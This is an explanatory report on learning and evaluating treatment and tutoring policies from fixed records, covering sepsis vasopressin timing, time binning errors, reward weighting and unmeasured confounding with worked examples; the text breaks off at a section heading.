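# Learning safer decisions from limited records: off-policy evaluation and conservative reinforcement learning in education and healthcare

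## The problem of learning decisions without free trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on what it did. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to increase its total score. This suits problems in which the benefits of a good decision appear only later, as they do in much of medicine and teaching. Most machine learning in healthcare has so far been used for prediction, but forecasting which patients will deteriorate does not settle what to do about them. Perera, Habib and colleagues draw this distinction in *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare.

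Algorithms usually learn to make decisions through many trials and many errors. The deep Q-network, a standard algorithm, needs hundreds of millions of interactions to learn a good way of acting, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), a dissertation on tutoring software and clinical care. Interactions with a video game use only computing time, but in a hospital each one is an hour of a patient's treatment.

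Hospitals and tutoring systems hold large records of past decisions and their outcomes. Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn a better way of making decisions from these records alone. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new way of making decisions would work before anyone uses it.

### A drug decision and a teaching decision

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In septic shock, the patient's blood pressure also stays dangerously low, and doctors give vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, starting with norepinephrine. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest adding a second drug, vasopressin, for patients on escalating doses of norepinephrine, but that recommendation does not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation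 in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) set out to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin. They divided each hospital stay into hours, up to 120 after the onset of shock, and treated each hour as a decision about whether to start the drug.

The teaching case is a maths tutor, software that sets a student exercises and responds to each step. For each exercise, the tutor can show a worked example, with the solution laid out, or have the student solve the problem alone. Worked examples tend to help beginners, but they become redundant for stronger students and can get in the way. The right choice therefore changes as the student learns, partly because of the tutor's earlier choices. Islam's tutor teaches probability and has a middle option in which the student and software share the steps. The tutor in *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent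 Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) teaches logic proofs. It chooses between a full problem, a "guided" example with justifications to fill in, and a "buggy" example with planted errors to fix.

Both teams had to write their problem in the same form before any algorithm could work on it:

| | Septic shock, Kalimouttou and colleagues | Logic tutor, Tithi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
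| Step | One hour | One training problem |
| State | 14 changing features (vital signs, laboratory results, organ support) plus baseline facts such as age | 74 features: mastery of each rule, timing, use of hints |
| Action | Start vasopressin, or do not | Full problem, guided example or buggy example |
| Reward | Weighted mix of in-hospital death, lactate, blood pressure, organ-failure score and norepinephrine dose | Test score × (1 − normalised time on the problem) |
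| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Records for learning | 3,608 patients | 103 students, 1,570 steps |

### States, rewards and values

The state $s_t$ is the description of the patient or student at step $t$, the action $a_t$ is what the agent does there, and the reward $r_t$ is the number that scores the result. One patient's or student's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, written $\tau$. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

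$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $H$ is the last step. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses the vasopressin study as its example, give two of the study's reward numbers: −20 for a death and +1 for a fall in norepinephrine dose. Take a patient whose dose falls in each of the first three hours and who dies in the tenth. Counting only those two components, the return is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 - 20 \times 0.99^9$, or about −15.3.

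The discount factor strongly affects how far ahead the agent plans. At 0.99 per hour, a death two days ahead still counts for −12.3. At 0.90 it counts for −0.13, and the agent effectively plans about ten hours ahead. Murray and colleagues describe the whole range from 0.90 to 0.99 as heavily weighted towards the long term, but with hourly steps that description fits 0.99 much better than 0.90.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy produced the records and here reflects the habits of many clinicians, while the target policy is the new one under study. The two can differ widely. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that clinicians in three external datasets started vasopressin in 31% of patients, whereas 87% would have received it under the learned rule.

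Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, set out the standard formal frame, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $d_0$ of starting states, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and the discount factor. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of a trajectory's states and actions is

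$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\,\pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{H} T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

When one policy replaces another, only the $\pi$ terms change. The patient's physiology, which sits in $T$, stays as it was, and that is what makes it possible in principle to learn about one policy from records of another. The value of a policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

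Two finer-grained quantities do most of the work in the algorithms. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ would choose in $s$. The Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the ones that come after it:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

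Suppose, for illustration, that the tutor's student has either a shaky or a sound grasp of the material, that under the current policy a sound student has a value of 80 and a shaky one 50, and that the only reward comes at the final test. A worked example makes a shaky student sound with probability 0.6, and a problem does so with probability 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-value of the worked example is $0.99 \times (0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 50) = 67.3$, and that of the problem is 61.4. If the values 80 and 50 are right, we can compare the two actions without following a student to the end of the course. In practice, those values are also estimates. If the process is known and the discount factor is below 1, we can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the estimates converge on the true Q-function. With limited records, errors in the estimated value of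 one state carry over into the Q-values of actions that lead to it.

All of this depends on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption rarely holds for real patients. Of two patients with identical readings, one may be recovering while the other is deteriorating, but a policy that uses only those readings has to treat them alike. Murray and colleagues raise this problem, known as state aliasing, with the vasopressin study, whose 14 features omit recent trends and the timing of antibiotics. The formal remedy is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on a hidden true state and may base its action on the history of observations. Researchers disagree on which model to use, even for a single disease. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic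 Sepsis Treatment* (2026) treats 48 clinical variables as the full state, while *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses the partially observable version for the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

### Why the agent cannot simply experiment

An agent that learns by trial and error has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, including some that turn out badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from fixed data where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. In septic shock, exploration is all four. Of the 3,608 patients from whom Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their rule, 44% died in hospital, so clinicians can rarely justify trying a dose just to see what happens.

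The tutor is a milder case, since a badly chosen exercise wastes some of a student's time. Islam describes it as common practice to collect data by letting a tutor make random but reasonable choices for a whole cohort. But Islam rules out open-ended learning on live students because it can be unethical and the researcher may not have permission.

Slow outcomes would hinder trial and error even if nobody came to harm. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a study in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho whose main outcome is death within 28 days. It compares two thresholds for starting vasopressin, one four times as high as the other. The trial is sensible, but it tests only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, which could also depend on lactate, time since onset and a dozen other things. An agent that waited 28 days for each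 batch of outcomes before adjusting its rule would make about 13 adjustments a year.

Participants are also scarce. The largest dataset Islam reports using for a single policy covers 2,716 students over 13 semesters, about 209 a semester. If each student supplied a hundred decisions, collecting a hundred million at that rate would take nearly 5,000 semesters.

Roboticists often get round such limits by training a policy in a simulator and then moving it to the real machine. Engineers can model the mechanics of a robot arm fairly well, but nobody can do the same for a person learning probability. Islam calls accurate simulated students incredibly challenging to build because human learning is so poorly understood. Researchers have tried to simulate sepsis patients. MedGym, the environment in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generates patients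 from models of intensive-care records. Its reward covers five of the six organ systems in the usual clinical score of organ failure, leaving out the blood because its builders could not model it reliably. Such an environment is useful for comparing algorithms under known conditions, but it is built from the records, so it provides no independent evidence about treatments that they lack.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

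Levine and colleagues separate three arrangements that the literature easily runs together. In online learning, the current policy acts, collects data and improves on the basis of that data. In off-policy learning, the agent also reuses data from its earlier policies, yet each new version still goes out and gathers more. In offline learning somebody collected the data once, under a behaviour policy that may be unknown, and the new policy acts only after training has finished. (The "off-policy" in off-policy evaluation means only that the records come from a different policy than the one under assessment. The records are normally fixed.)

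An offline agent cannot test its estimates as it learns. An online agent that overrates a drug will give it, see the poor result and lower its estimate, whereas an offline agent's mistake surfaces after training, when a patient receives the drug. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, which develops a pipeline for offline learning, warns that offline algorithms are sensitive to their settings and often yield policies that do well in development and fail in use. One response is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the records barely support.

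Evaluating a policy and learning one are different tasks, although the same study often does both. Evaluation estimates the value of a given target policy. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that the standard version estimates whether new patients, as a group, would do better under treatment A than under B. Estimating whether one particular patient would have survived under B is harder and needs further assumptions about what caused that patient's outcome. Even the group estimate goes wrong if the records lack the relevant cases, or if doctors chose treatments for reasons nobody recorded.

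Learning a policy means searching many candidates for the one with the highest value. It has all the difficulties of evaluation, and it also tends to select policies whose values are overestimated, because it picks the highest estimate. For this reason, Kalimouttou and colleagues learned their rule on one group of patients and evaluated it on others.

### Sample efficiency and reliability

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), a survey of offline reinforcement learning theory, defines statistical efficiency as the number of samples needed to reach a given level of performance. This report uses "sample efficiency" in the same sense, so a more efficient method needs less data to produce a decision or estimate of a given quality. Reliability is the degree to which that decision or estimate holds up when someone acts on it. Part of reliability can be expressed as a formal guarantee, such as that with probability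 at least $1-\delta$, a method's policy falls short of the best possible value by no more than $\epsilon$. But the guarantee depends on assumptions, and $\delta$ does not account for the chance that they are false.

A method can gain efficiency but lose reliability by making an assumption that may be false. Suppose 100 students fall into ten types, ten of each, and their gains from worked examples vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Estimating the average gain separately for each type leaves a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of about 6.3 points. Assuming that all types gain equally lets the analyst pool the students, which cuts the standard error to 2 points. But if one type gains 15 points less than the average, the pooled estimate overstates that type's gain by about 15 points while appearing three times as precise, and more data will not reduce this error.

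Che describes how theoretical researchers look for the weakest assumptions under which a manageable amount of data is enough. Each stronger assumption shrinks the set of problems to which the result applies. If rewards and transitions are both linear in a known list of features, a manageable number of complete trajectories that cover a single good policy is enough. But if the analyst assumes only that the model can represent that policy's value, no algorithm can solve every such problem with a manageable number of such trajectories.

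Islam's classroom study shows how much less data a policy can need. In an experiment with 104 undergraduates, which also included a non-adaptive group, a policy derived from the decisions of 244 students led to higher final test scores than one derived from the records of 2,716, after adjustment for the students' starting level. The policy from the smaller set used apprenticeship learning, which assumes that the people in the records chose well or nearly well, so it does not have to infer from outcomes which actions work. The two policies also differed in algorithm and in the span of their data, so the result does not isolate the assumption's effect. When the assumption fails, the learned policies can suffer. In another of Islam's experiments, adding weaker students' records without ranking them by quality made the policies worse.

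An analyst first turns the records into a decision problem, checks which policies the records can support conclusions about, and estimates the value of a new policy, either by reweighting past cases or by fitting models. The analyst then learns a policy that stays close to the evidence, chooses between candidates, bounds the risk of doing worse than current practice, and collects new data within limits. Trials with patients and students come last, to test whether the estimates were right.

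## Turning patient and student records into a decision problem

A hospital record is a list of timestamped events: a blood glucose reading at 10:05, a change in a drip rate at 10:20, a discharge summary a week later. To turn this list into states, actions and rewards, an analyst has to decide which patients to include, what to put in the state, which treatments to distinguish, how to divide time and what to reward. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained one algorithm on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients while varying several of these choices. Settings that had looked equally reasonable produced policies with clinically large differences.

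### Who is included

Many sepsis studies use MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, but they select different patients from it. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, kept 7,501 patients from one version of the database, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* kept 25,370 stays from the same version. Xu and colleagues excluded stays shorter than 24 hours and patients with more than 60% of their data missing.

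Strict rules like these give fuller trajectories, but they select patients by length of stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. A 24-hour minimum removes the patients who died or recovered fastest. The policy is then learned without data on them, and a doctor using it in the second hour cannot tell which patients they will be. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, warn that their own 8-hour minimum may have introduced selection bias.

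Patients whose doctors withdrew treatment are harder to handle. Doctors reduce these patients' drugs as they deteriorate instead of increasing them, and an agent trained on their records may learn to do the same. Ren and Liao found that one medical model, MedDT, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to resuscitation guidelines, and records of withdrawn treatment are one possible cause. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes these admissions. But that rule also uses information from the future, and it mostly removes deaths, so the remaining patients are more likely to survive than those the policy will be used on. Ending the trajectory at the decision to withdraw would keep the earlier hours, but the analyst would have to choose a reward for that ending.

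Students who quit a course before the final test pose the same problem. If the analyst excludes them because they have no score, a tutor that drives weak students away can look successful.

### What counts as the state

Lu and colleagues say that a state needs both confounders and effect modifiers. Confounders influence both the treatment choice and the outcome, and leaving one out biases the estimated effect of the treatment. Effect modifiers change how well a treatment works, and without them the policy cannot adapt to the patient. Including both kinds favors a state with many features, but *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* notes that a robust state is hard to derive from many features when data are limited. The logic tutor's records, for example, held fewer than two students per feature.

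The state should include past treatment. When Lu and colleagues left it out, the average recommended dose rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids, and the agent recommended some vasopressor at every time point. They attribute this to the cumulative harm from these treatments. Patients who have already had a lot of fluid do worse and also tend to receive less of it later, so if the state omits their history, low doses look harmful and high doses look safe. Three earlier sepsis studies that used similar algorithms had all omitted past treatment. A similar error could occur in tutoring if the state omits how many worked examples a student has already seen.

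The age of each measurement also matters. Analysts usually fill gaps by carrying the last value forward, but a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of a patient's current condition. Xu and colleagues therefore add the time since the last observation to the state.

Many teams use a recurrent neural network, which reads the observations in order, to compress the whole history into a short list of numbers. Lu and colleagues tried two common types of network and got different policies, with no clinical reason to prefer either. Changing only the random starting point of training also changed the recommended vasopressor doses. The policies' estimated values stayed similar, so they gave no basis for choosing between the policies.

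An easy check is to compare the policy with clinicians separately for mild and severe cases. Among patients with low organ-failure scores, Lu and colleagues' agents were five to seven times as likely as physicians to give vasopressors. Among the sickest patients, physicians commonly gave maximum doses of both treatments, while the agents rarely did. Lu and colleagues suspect that the state did not account for severity.

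### Which actions to distinguish

The usual sepsis set-up has 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor, while the vasopressin study had only two actions. For mechanical ventilation, Xu and colleagues combined levels of three ventilator settings into 18 actions. For dialysis, they let the agent choose any flow rate from 0 to 60 ml/kg per hour.

Finer distinctions between actions or between students allow more precise advice but leave fewer examples of each case. If the logic tutor's 1,570 recorded steps are evenly spread, they give about 520 examples of each of its three actions. With 25 actions, there would be about 63 examples of each, and fewer still for any particular kind of student.

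Coarse dose levels hide differences between the doses they group together. Sun and Tang's top vasopressor level covers every dose of at least 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The estimated effect of that level is an average over the doses clinicians gave within it, and a nurse advised to use that level would still not know what dose to set. The boundaries between levels also need to be justified. Many studies set them at quantiles of the recorded doses, which makes the levels equally common but means that the same level covers different doses in another hospital. Sun and Tang used clinically relevant boundaries instead.

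### How time is divided

Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect decisions at regular intervals, so analysts divide each hospital stay into windows of equal length and summarise the data in each one, a process called binning. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 used data resampled to regular intervals. In sepsis research, 4-hour windows became the standard after the 2018 AI Clinician study.

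Take an invented patient on an insulin drip, with a glucose of 7 mmol/L at 7:00 and 15 at 10:05. A nurse raises the insulin rate at 10:20. At 11:20 the glucose is 11 and the nurse leaves the rate alone, and at 13:00 it is 8. With 4-hour windows starting at 4:00, 8:00 and 12:00, the analyst can record the 10:20 decision in several ways:

| Where the state comes from | Glucose in the state | Action | Glucose in the next state |
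|---|---|---|---|
| Same window as the action | 13 (mean of 15 and 11) | Raise insulin | 8 |
| Preceding window | 7 | Raise insulin | 13 |
| Last reading before the action | 15 | Raise insulin | 11, one hour later |

When state and action come from the same window, the state includes a reading that the nurse took after raising the insulin. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo examine this error in *Off by a Beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). At the bedside, an agent has to choose a treatment before it takes effect, but here the agent learns from states that already include the effect. If a drug works quickly, the patients who received it look better in the averaged state than they were when the doctor decided. The patients who still look very ill are mostly those who did not receive the drug or did not respond to it. A new patient who looks very ill before treatment resembles this group, so the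 drug seems useless.

According to Emory University, where Tang works, the team found this error in 80% of the papers they investigated on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, including their own earlier work. Policies trained this way would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In the team's simulations, a policy learned with the error left mortality unchanged, while correcting the error led to an 8–10% decrease, though Emory gives no baseline death rate for that figure. The evaluation will not reveal the error if the test data contain the same misalignment.

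The team corrects this by shifting the actions one step, which pairs each window's state with the next window's treatment. The state then contains nothing that happened after the treatment. But in the example, the reading of 15 that prompted the nurse to act now falls into the next state. The record shows a patient with normal glucose who received more insulin and then had high glucose, as if the insulin had raised it.

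Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal happens in the MIMIC records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a decrease or a stop. Over 70% of these pairs fell within one window and so came out in the wrong causal order, and the share rose with longer windows. This is expected, because the median delay between a high reading and the response was 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart, placed at random, share a window about 77% of the time on an hourly grid and about 94% of the time on a 4-hour grid. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

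Lu and colleagues avoided both errors differently, by ending each window at the moment of treatment and moving later measurements into the next one, so the state includes the reading that triggered the treatment. They describe this approach as rare in reinforcement learning.

Binning can create confounding even when it reverses no pair, because a window's average discards the individual values and times that the clinician acted on. Schulam and Saria (2018) show this in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*. In their simulation, a model fitted to coarse windows estimated that an action had the opposite of its true effect. The bias grew as the simulated decisions depended more on recent measurements, and it disappeared when the decisions ignored them. Records from a tutor that chooses exercises at random would therefore not have this particular bias.

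### The simulated insulin trial

To find out how much the distortion matters in practice, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies of insulin algorithms. Eighteen patients supplied training data, and the final policies were tested on six others. The simulator advanced in 10-minute steps, but each insulin decision lasted a random time between 10 minutes and 2 hours. The records came from a partly trained agent that stood in for the clinician and performed well but could still improve.

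The team then trained three algorithms on four versions of those records: unprocessed, resampled every 10 minutes, and binned into 2-hour or 4-hour windows. One algorithm imitated the recorded decisions, and the other two, implicit and conservative Q-learning, were designed to improve on them while staying close to the recorded data. Although the binned versions already used the shifted windows, training on resampled data cut performance by up to 60% compared with unprocessed data, and every agent trained on 4-hour windows did worse than the policy that produced the records.

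Evaluation on the binned records did not reveal the problem. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which fits the new policy's Q-function to existing records, predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. It used the same reversed pairs the agents had learned from.

With records resampled every 10 minutes, FQE was fairly accurate, but the agents still mostly failed to beat the original policy. They had learned as if they could correct a dose every 10 minutes, but in practice a dose might run for 2 hours.

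Real losses could be smaller or larger than 60%. The simulator drew the gaps between decisions at random, whereas clinicians come back sooner when a patient is getting worse. Frost and colleagues also say their simple environment may exaggerate the effect of binning. The reversed pairs, though, come from real patients.

### Keeping the natural intervals

A semi-Markov decision process lets the time between decisions vary. If $\Delta$ is the number of clock steps until the next decision, the Bellman equation becomes

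$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta-1}\gamma^{i} r_{i} + \gamma^{\Delta}\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward $i$ clock steps after the decision, and the average runs over $\Delta$ as well as the next state and action. The model adds up the rewards during the gap and discounts the future by the time that has actually passed. If $\Delta$ is always 1, this is the ordinary equation.

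Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, apply a semi-Markov model to warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust at irregular clinic visits. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, an outcome one week away keeps 0.93 of its value, and an outcome eight weeks away keeps 0.57. A model that treats every visit as one equal step would give both 0.99. In a test problem with variable timing, only the semi-Markov versions of their algorithms learned the best policy. The method requires the reward between visits, when nothing is measured, so Fatemi and colleagues interpolated linearly between measurements.

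The insulin simulator marked every decision, including decisions to keep the current rate. In real hospital records, a nurse who looks at a reading and changes nothing may leave no trace, so the analyst has to guess when a decision took place. Warfarin visits do not have this problem, and neither do tutors, which choose an exercise at a definite moment. With tutoring data, the analyst still has to compute the state using only data from before the exercise starts. If "hints used" includes hints on the current problem, the state contains the action's effects, as in the hospital data.

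Researchers who keep regular windows have to choose their length. Sun and Tang learned policies with 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-hour steps on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, using the shifted alignment and scaling fluid levels to step length. They tested each policy on records divided into steps of each length. The 1- and 2-hour policies were the most stable and did best overall when the algorithm used a fixed estimate of clinicians' habits, but the pattern changed when it learned that estimate alongside the policy.

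The differences were small. Sun and Tang scored survival as 100 and death as 0, so their values are in effect survival percentages. On hourly records, the 2-hour policy's estimate was 96.3 (95% confidence interval 94.1 to 98.0), compared with 94.1 for the clinicians. They learned the policies with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, regardless of step length. Survival two days ahead therefore counted for 62% of its full value with hourly steps and 94% with 8-hour steps, which may account for some of the differences.

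Shorter steps also leave less usable data for evaluating a new policy. Each extra step is another chance for the policy to disagree with the clinicians, and a patient whose treatment differs from the policy's provides little information about that policy. The test set held about 2,750 stays. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information, was 48 for the hourly policy on hourly records and 306 for the 8-hour policy on 8-hour records. Longer windows thus make the estimate look more precise by discarding the timing that Frost and colleagues found to be essential.

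### What to reward

The simplest reward is the final outcome, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death, or a student's score on the final test. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such rewards as less prone to misspecification, but they make learning less sample-efficient and value estimates more variable. The record of a student who solves 15 problems contains 15 decisions but only one test score, which does not show which problems helped.

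A reward based on mortality must specify the period in which deaths count. Xu and colleagues count deaths before discharge from intensive care, arguing that an agent should not be penalized for events 60 days later that it could not control. The argument has some merit, but this rule gives a policy full credit for discharging a patient who dies the following week. A survival reward also treats all survivors alike, including those with lasting organ damage. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses a language model to grade discharge summaries from 1 to 5, and learns a reward that ranks better-graded stays higher. The resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, and with about the same mortality as policies learned from outcome rewards.

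Intermediate rewards give feedback at every step. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rewards any fall in the predicted log-odds of death. If a patient's predicted risk falls from 40% to 25%, the odds halve and the reward is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But the prediction is based on patients who received usual care, so it may be wrong for patients treated under a different policy. The predictor was also only 73.1% accurate. Cruder proxies can lead the agent to improve a measurement without improving the patient's health. For example, Xu and colleagues note that a +1 reward for keeping blood pressure in a target range encourages the use of drugs that raise it directly.

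Potential-based shaping is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The analyst gives each state a health score $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{H+1}\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final score is set to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no action can change the starting state. The guarantee holds only relative to the original reward, so that reward must still be right. Xu and colleagues keep the form of the health score but drop the mortality reward and add a cost for treatment, so the guarantee does not apply to their method.

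Most proxies have no such protection, and their weights can decide the result. Murray and colleagues object that the vasopressin study's weights, −20 for a death and +1 for each fall in the norepinephrine dose, lack empirical calibration, and that small repeated rewards can add up and dominate the policy. Take two invented treatment plans, without discounting:

| | Hours with a falling dose | Risk of death | Return if death is −20 | Return if death is −100 |
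|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 30% | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Plan B | 4 | 20% | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 20 = −16 |

The agent chooses plan A when the penalty is 20 and plan B when it is 100. The switch happens at 60. Below that, the agent chooses plan A, which gives six more hours of falling doses per patient but causes ten more deaths per hundred patients.

The logic tutor's reward, test score × (1 − normalised time), similarly trades test scores against time. An exercise that leads to a score of 80 with a normalised time of 0.5 earns 40. One that leads to a score of 60 with a normalised time of 0.2 earns 48, so the tutor would choose it even though the student learns less. Before training anything, an analyst can work out the break-even points and ask doctors or teachers whether they would accept the trade.

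## Checking what the records can and cannot answer

Once an analyst has defined the states, actions and rewards, software will estimate the value of any policy, even if the records contain little evidence about it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that analysts must therefore check coverage and causal assumptions before searching for a better policy, rather than discuss them afterwards as limitations. Algorithms that stay close to the data extrapolate less, but Zhao points out that they cannot make up for data that do not identify the causal effect.

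### Three conditions for a causal reading

A recorded death rate describes the patients who happened to receive a drug. A policy's value concerns what would happen if the policy chose who received it. Let $Y(a)$ be the return that a patient would have under the sequence of actions $a$, whether or not the patient received it, and let $Y$ be the return on record. Let $h_t$ be the recorded history before decision $t$, $A_t$ the action taken there, $\mu$ the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the target policy. Getting from the records to the policy's value takes three conditions:

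| Condition | In words | In symbols | Can the records test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded return is the one that belongs to the recorded actions | $Y = Y(a)$ for a patient who received $a$ | Partly, by checking what each label meant in practice |
| Coverage (positivity) | Clinicians sometimes took every action that the target policy might take | $\mu(a_t \mid h_t) > 0$ whenever $\pi(a_t \mid h_t) > 0$ | Yes, by counting cases |
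| No unmeasured confounding | Among patients with the same recorded history, the action is unrelated to how they would fare under any treatment | $A_t \perp Y(a) \mid h_t$ for every $t$ and $a$ | No, though other evidence can refute it |

Consistency fails when one label covers treatments with different effects, as a top dose level with no upper limit does. It also fails when the record shows an order that nobody carried out. If all three conditions hold, then the value of the target policy is

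$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\,Y \prod_{t=0}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}\right]$$

and everything on the right-hand side is either on record or, like $\mu$, something the analyst can estimate from the records.

### A drug that looks harmful

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

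| | Received the drug | Died | No drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 48 (12%) |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 98 (19.6%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both severity groups, yet 34% of treated patients died, compared with 19.6% of untreated patients, because most treated patients were already severely ill. To adjust for severity, the analyst weights each severity group's death rates by its share of all patients, which is half for each group. If everyone received the drug, $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 10 = 25\%$ would die. If nobody did, $0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 12 = 31\%$ would die.

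If nobody recorded severity, the analyst has only the bottom row. Under current practice, 26.8% of patients die. Never giving the drug has an apparent death rate of 19.6%, so that policy seems to save 72 lives per thousand patients, when it would actually cause 42 more deaths per thousand. Adding ten million records would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate wrong.

Hidden factors like this are common in hospitals. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) cites a conversation with an emergency physician, who said that unrecorded conditions often influence the first antibiotic decision in sepsis. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis and therefore the antibiotics. Clinicians also act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them. The same problem arises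 in a classroom if a teacher overrides the tutor whenever a student seems tired.

### Whether the records cover the new policy

If the doctors had given the drug to every severe patient, the table would have no death rate for untreated severe patients, and no adjustment could supply one. A fitted model would still return a number, but it would be extrapolating from mild patients.

Coverage also shrinks with every decision. If clinicians' choices match a new policy 70% of the time at each hour, the share of patients whose whole treatment matches it is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, after ten hours and 0.08% after twenty. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their vasopressin rule from 3,608 patients. In a group that size, about 100 patients would still match after ten hours and about 3 after twenty. A policy can therefore meet the formal coverage condition and still be impossible to evaluate.

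Counting is harder when each patient has dozens of features, because no two histories are the same. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) fits a decision tree to clinicians' choices. Each end point of the tree groups patients who were treated similarly, so an analyst can see how often each action occurred there. Doctors can also check the tree's variables and point out what is missing. The new policies use only the most common actions at each end point. In records of rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, these policies had higher estimated values, on average, than current practice, while the estimates for policies from offline reinforcement learning had high variance. However, a policy built this way can never recommend a promising action that doctors rarely take.

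### Estimating the behaviour policy

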